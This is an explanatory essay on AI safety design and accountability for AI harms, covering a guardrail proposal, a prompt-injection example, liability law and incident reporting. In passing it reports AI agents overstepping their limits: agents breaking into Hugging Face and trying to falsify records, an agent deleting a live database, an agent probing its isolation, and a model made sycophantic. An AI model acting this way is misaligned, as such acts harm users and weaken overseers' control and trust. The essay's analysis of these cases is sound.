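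Bengio and colleagues want to build a model that has no reason to cause harm. Their proposed Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a sentence from a blog becomes "someone claimed this", with the source and date. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it has no direct incentive to flatter or manipulate them.

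If the system needs to act, ordinary code around the Predictor chooses the actions, and a guardrail checks them. The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm, expressed as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

It compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it does nothing, and blocks the action if the difference exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% without the action and 0.5% with it. The log-odds differ by about 1.6, so a threshold of 1 blocks the action and a threshold of 2 allows it.

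Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous behind this guardrail. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As a rough illustration of why that is unlikely, suppose it required 20 particular errors, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring by accident. If the errors were independent, the probability of all 20 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰. Real errors can be related, so the proof relies on assumptions about the training process rather than on independence.

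The guarantee is narrow and does not cover misuse by people or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its effects on the world, which is a common way to train AI agents. The paper lists what a method for sorting facts and claims must achieve but does not supply a finished one. Someone could also build a dangerous agent around a safe Predictor by writing different code. So even this ambitious plan for a safer model depends on a restricted scaffold and on the people who control it.

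### Choosing where to act

These arguments suggest some features to look for when deciding where to prevent a particular harm.

| Feature of the hazard | Where to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same fault appears in unrelated products | Model | A chatbot that flatters everyone |
| Removing some authority would prevent the damage whatever the model did | Surroundings | An AI agent that can delete a live database but never needs to |
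| The danger depends on local facts that the developer cannot know | Surroundings | A weapons alarm that goes straight to armed police |
| Nobody trustworthy will control the surroundings | Model, before release, and the defences of possible victims | Downloadable weights that could help criminals |
| The model may look for ways around a safeguard | Both | An agent that searches for gaps in its isolation |
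| Nobody could repair the harm or learn from a first case | Both, before the event | Help with a biological weapon |

A hazard may have several of these features. If either of the last two applies, both the model and the deployment system need good measures, and those measures should not share a weakness. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with whatever the decision-maker can change soonest. For example, a deployer usually can't retrain a model but can choose a different one.

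A small company might use an AI agent to answer emails from strangers. The company should first remove any authority the agent doesn't need, such as permission to access payroll or make payments. But the agent still has to read customers' messages and write replies, so an email with hidden instructions could trick it into revealing private information.

The choice of model matters a lot here, because the models in ROGUE-AI differed widely in how often untrusted instructions led them to cause harm. The company should choose one with a low rate. It should also have software check outgoing messages for private data, because although Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 such sessions, its true rate could still be about 2% (3/138). If the company received 100 such emails a day, that could mean two leaks a day.

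## Who answers for a harm with many causes?

If a dozen factors contributed to a harm, the people behind each one can point to the other eleven. Critics of the systems approach therefore worry that blaming "the system" lets everyone avoid responsibility.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, as Dobbe recounts, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, relying partly on software that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The entire Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, but a collective resignation doesn't establish who should have stopped the accusations.

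In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described what he called the "problem of many hands". When many officials shape a decision, each one's part can look too small to blame, however bad the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and noted that people can also avoid responsibility by blaming the computer.

Dobbe follows Leveson in calling blame "the enemy of safety", because people who fear punishment keep quiet about what they know. He thinks critics misread system safety when they accuse it of diverting accountability from people. He recommends a "just culture", an idea from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, in which an organisation decides in advance how it will judge risky acts, who will judge them, and who picks the judges. A just culture may be fair to employees, but it offers little to outsiders who have been harmed and want compensation.

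### The nearest human

In practice, blame seldom spreads evenly. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company that made it.

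Rules that require human oversight can create crumple zones. Dobbe cites a warning that such oversight may amount to "rubber stamping" and leave front-line staff to take the blame for wider failures. For example, an employee who has to approve 500 of an AI agent's actions in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each, without a break. If the employee approves a disastrous action, the record will show that a human made the decision.

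Not every blamed operator is in a crumple zone. Grigorev could have refused the `destroy` command, so some of the blame fits.

### Does AI have a system designer?

When a harm has many causes, Vision Zero requires one party, the system designer, to act, whoever was at fault. This works best if the designer knows about the duty before the next accident. Every public road has an authority that runs it, but who controls an AI deployment varies. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was the obvious party to act because it had trained the models, ran the agents and controlled the machines. Replit controlled its customers' databases but may not have controlled the model. If a criminal runs a downloaded model at home, there may be no suitable party.

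The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming who is responsible. It separates the "provider", which puts an AI system on the market, from the "deployer", which uses it. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must make human oversight possible, and the deployer must assign competent people to do it. Separate duties avoid Sweden's difficulty in writing one law for almost everybody. A company could do something similar by writing a name in each cell of its matrix.

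### Crashes the carmaker did not cause

Courts had to decide long ago whether a manufacturer is responsible for an accident that somebody else started. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering column into his head. He sued General Motors over the design of the steering assembly, although the alleged defect did not cause the accident (*Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, 8th Cir. 1968).

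In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, the Eighth Circuit rejected General Motors' argument that a car's intended use does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them, though another federal appeals court had accepted that argument in 1966. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that drivers use cars on roads where collisions are bound to happen. Haddon had made much the same point about designers who ignored the crash phase.

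The resulting doctrine goes by the name of crashworthiness. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, summarised the rule: nobody has to build an accident-proof car, but a manufacturer must take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of foreseeable injury in a collision. *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* describes this as liability for "enhanced or greater injuries". The manufacturer owes only for the extra harm:

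liability = harm with the actual design − harm with a reasonable design

If a crash causes $400,000 of injuries but would have caused only $100,000 with a better steering column, the car's manufacturer owes $300,000. Whoever caused the crash may also be liable.

The same reasoning fits AI agents. A company that sells one can foresee that the model will sometimes choose the wrong command, so saying that the agent was never intended to delete live data would be a poor excuse. But American courts generally don't let people use product liability law to recover purely financial losses, so a business that loses its database usually has to rely on its contract, which the vendor probably wrote.

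### How a jury divided one crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested how far a carmaker must protect people from a careless driver. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

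According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for not paying attention, including once on that drive. He could clear each lockout by putting the car in park and back into drive. Tesla also told drivers not to use Autopilot on roads like this one, but the car let them. The plaintiffs argued that the easy reset and the lack of a road restriction were both design defects.

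In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Virginia Business gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that the result depended on who got hurt. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. Damages are therefore a poor measure of how much a design contributed to harm, since a carmaker with the same defect and the same share of fault in two crashes could pay millions for one and nothing for the other.

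Business groups support Tesla's appeal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They say the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking three features that were not standard in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They argue that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash, and that punishing a company for adding one safety technology without adding more will discourage innovation.

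Their best point is that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot too, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance. The argument about innovation is weaker, at least for the block on unsuitable roads, because Tesla had already identified where Autopilot was unsafe and told drivers so. Tesla relied on an active measure, and the lockouts gave it evidence that this driver was not cooperating.

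The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia have since asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

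Most such cases never reach a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S hit a parked fire engine at about 70 miles an hour, killing the car's driver. A judge had allowed the family to argue that the name "Autopilot" misled the driver. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a pattern of confidential settlements shortly before trial. These may compensate families, but they leave the public with no finding about what went wrong.

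### Chatbots and misuse

Two lawsuits raise the same issue for chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of the underlying model, which she treated as a component of the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much of the harm came from the model and how much from the app.

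In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, say that ChatGPT encouraged him. In November 2025, OpenAI replied that his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

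In California, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. OpenAI may struggle to show that a distressed teenager ignoring its terms was unforeseeable, especially since it acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The system's repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, but it also shows that the system detected signs of danger many times and let the conversation continue.

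### Two new liability laws

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out the excuse that Nissenbaum described. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer defend themselves by saying the AI acted autonomously. For example, OpenAI could not answer a claim over the Hugging Face intrusion simply by saying that its agents had acted on their own.

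Under AB 316, a company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was partly at fault. The law therefore limits blame to people and companies but does not specify how to divide it between them. It would still allow OpenAI's misuse defence, because that defence attributes the harm to a person.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does more for victims. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect or link that seems likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control, which could include a change like the one that made GPT-4o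 sycophantic.

Under the directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, which leaves the companies to deal with the problem of many hands. Suppose someone suffers €90,000 of harm. The developer of a defective model is one-third responsible, and the bankrupt company that built it into a product is two-thirds responsible. If each company owed only its own share, as Tesla did for the compensation in *Benavides*, the victim would get €30,000. Under the directive, the developer would have to pay the full €90,000 and then try to recover the bankrupt company's share.

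The directive has large gaps, though. Only individuals can claim, so a company in SaaStr's position would get nothing, and individuals cannot claim for the loss of data they used professionally. Free open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt. A hospital or employer that merely uses a defective AI system is generally not its manufacturer, so a victim would have to sue the hospital or employer under national law.

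Insurance may not fill the gaps either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. It advises insurers to consider excluding losses from failures at these companies for now, because one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. A small deployer could then be liable, without insurance, for a fault it didn't cause.

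### Why investigators leave fault to the courts

A court looks for someone who breached a duty to the victim, while an accident investigator looks for ways to prevent the next accident. NTSB investigations have no opposing parties and do not determine blame, and American law bars people from using the final reports as evidence in suits for damages. This gives companies and witnesses less reason to hide information.

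The NTSB's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the value of this approach. On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. Journalists focused on her, and the NTSB also named her inattention as the probable cause.

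The investigators also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to stop it from interfering with the automated system, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. As Dobbe notes, the NTSB named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and "inadequate safety culture" as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests. These findings belong in several cells of the matrix and suggest repairs that would work even with an inattentive driver.

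Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but the outcome is also close to what Elish warned about, since she was the only person convicted.

No comparable agency investigates AI incidents in general. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured technical report before settling a major claim, so that the claims process would also uncover what caused the harm. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to run a separate system for voluntary, anonymous reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the proposal would also help others.

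### What do companies have to report?

The EU and California already require some reports. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner if someone has died. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until 2028. The duty may therefore not yet bind many providers in late 2026.

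Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out what their reports should contain. Ezell and colleagues complained that a draft of this code called for a "root cause analysis" without explaining how to do one. Under the final version, which is more specific, developers should report the inputs, outputs and failed safeguards involved.

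California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Phase | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | The model involved; factors that contributed to its outputs | No specific item |
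| Event | Dates, chain of events, harmful outputs, failed safeguards, victims | Date, short description, why it qualifies, whether the developer was using the model internally |
| Post-event | What the developer has done or plans to do | No specific item |

The EU report would fill most of the model column and parts of the user and technical columns. The organisation column would have few entries in both, because neither list specifically includes who approved a release or ignored a warning. A deployer's permissions and backups might also be missing, since the developer writes the report and may not know about them.

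California's definition is also much narrower. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise such a risk. The Replit deletion would not qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents' attempts to falsify records met the test for deception. The intrusion fits the EU's code better, because the code explicitly includes serious cyberattacks involving a model. It is less clear how the AI Act applies to an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

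### Who responds after harm?

Companies seldom explain themselves, whatever the law requires. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had labelled 163 reports, about 48 incidents, as official responses from a developer or deployer, but only five of these were. Many of the others were reactions from victims or legislators, or replies to journalists in which a company blamed someone else. For example, after a sepsis prediction tool performed worse in a hospital than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

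Incidents with an obvious party to blame were less likely to have a labelled response than those with no known party. One organisation was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a labelled response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents but in 29% of those with a labelled response. These figures imply that about 4% of incidents where one organisation filled both roles had a labelled response, compared with about 15% of those where both parties were unknown.

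Most of the anonymous incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people who had not caused the harm. When fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents expected the school to act, although the incident had happened over the summer and outside school. The police investigated, and politicians promised new laws. Richards and colleagues think people may have reacted this way because there was no one to hold accountable. They add that the public debate largely overlooked social media companies, whose services let people share such images anonymously.

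The victim's standing also seemed to affect how companies responded. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened an inquiry when another of its products harmed an organisation. Where outside businesses had deployed a large company's language model, the researchers found no response from the model's developer.

These patterns are tentative because a few editors chose many of the reports. Blame also does not always fall on the nearest human. When Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists blamed Tesla and asked why it was allowed to sell an unfinished system.
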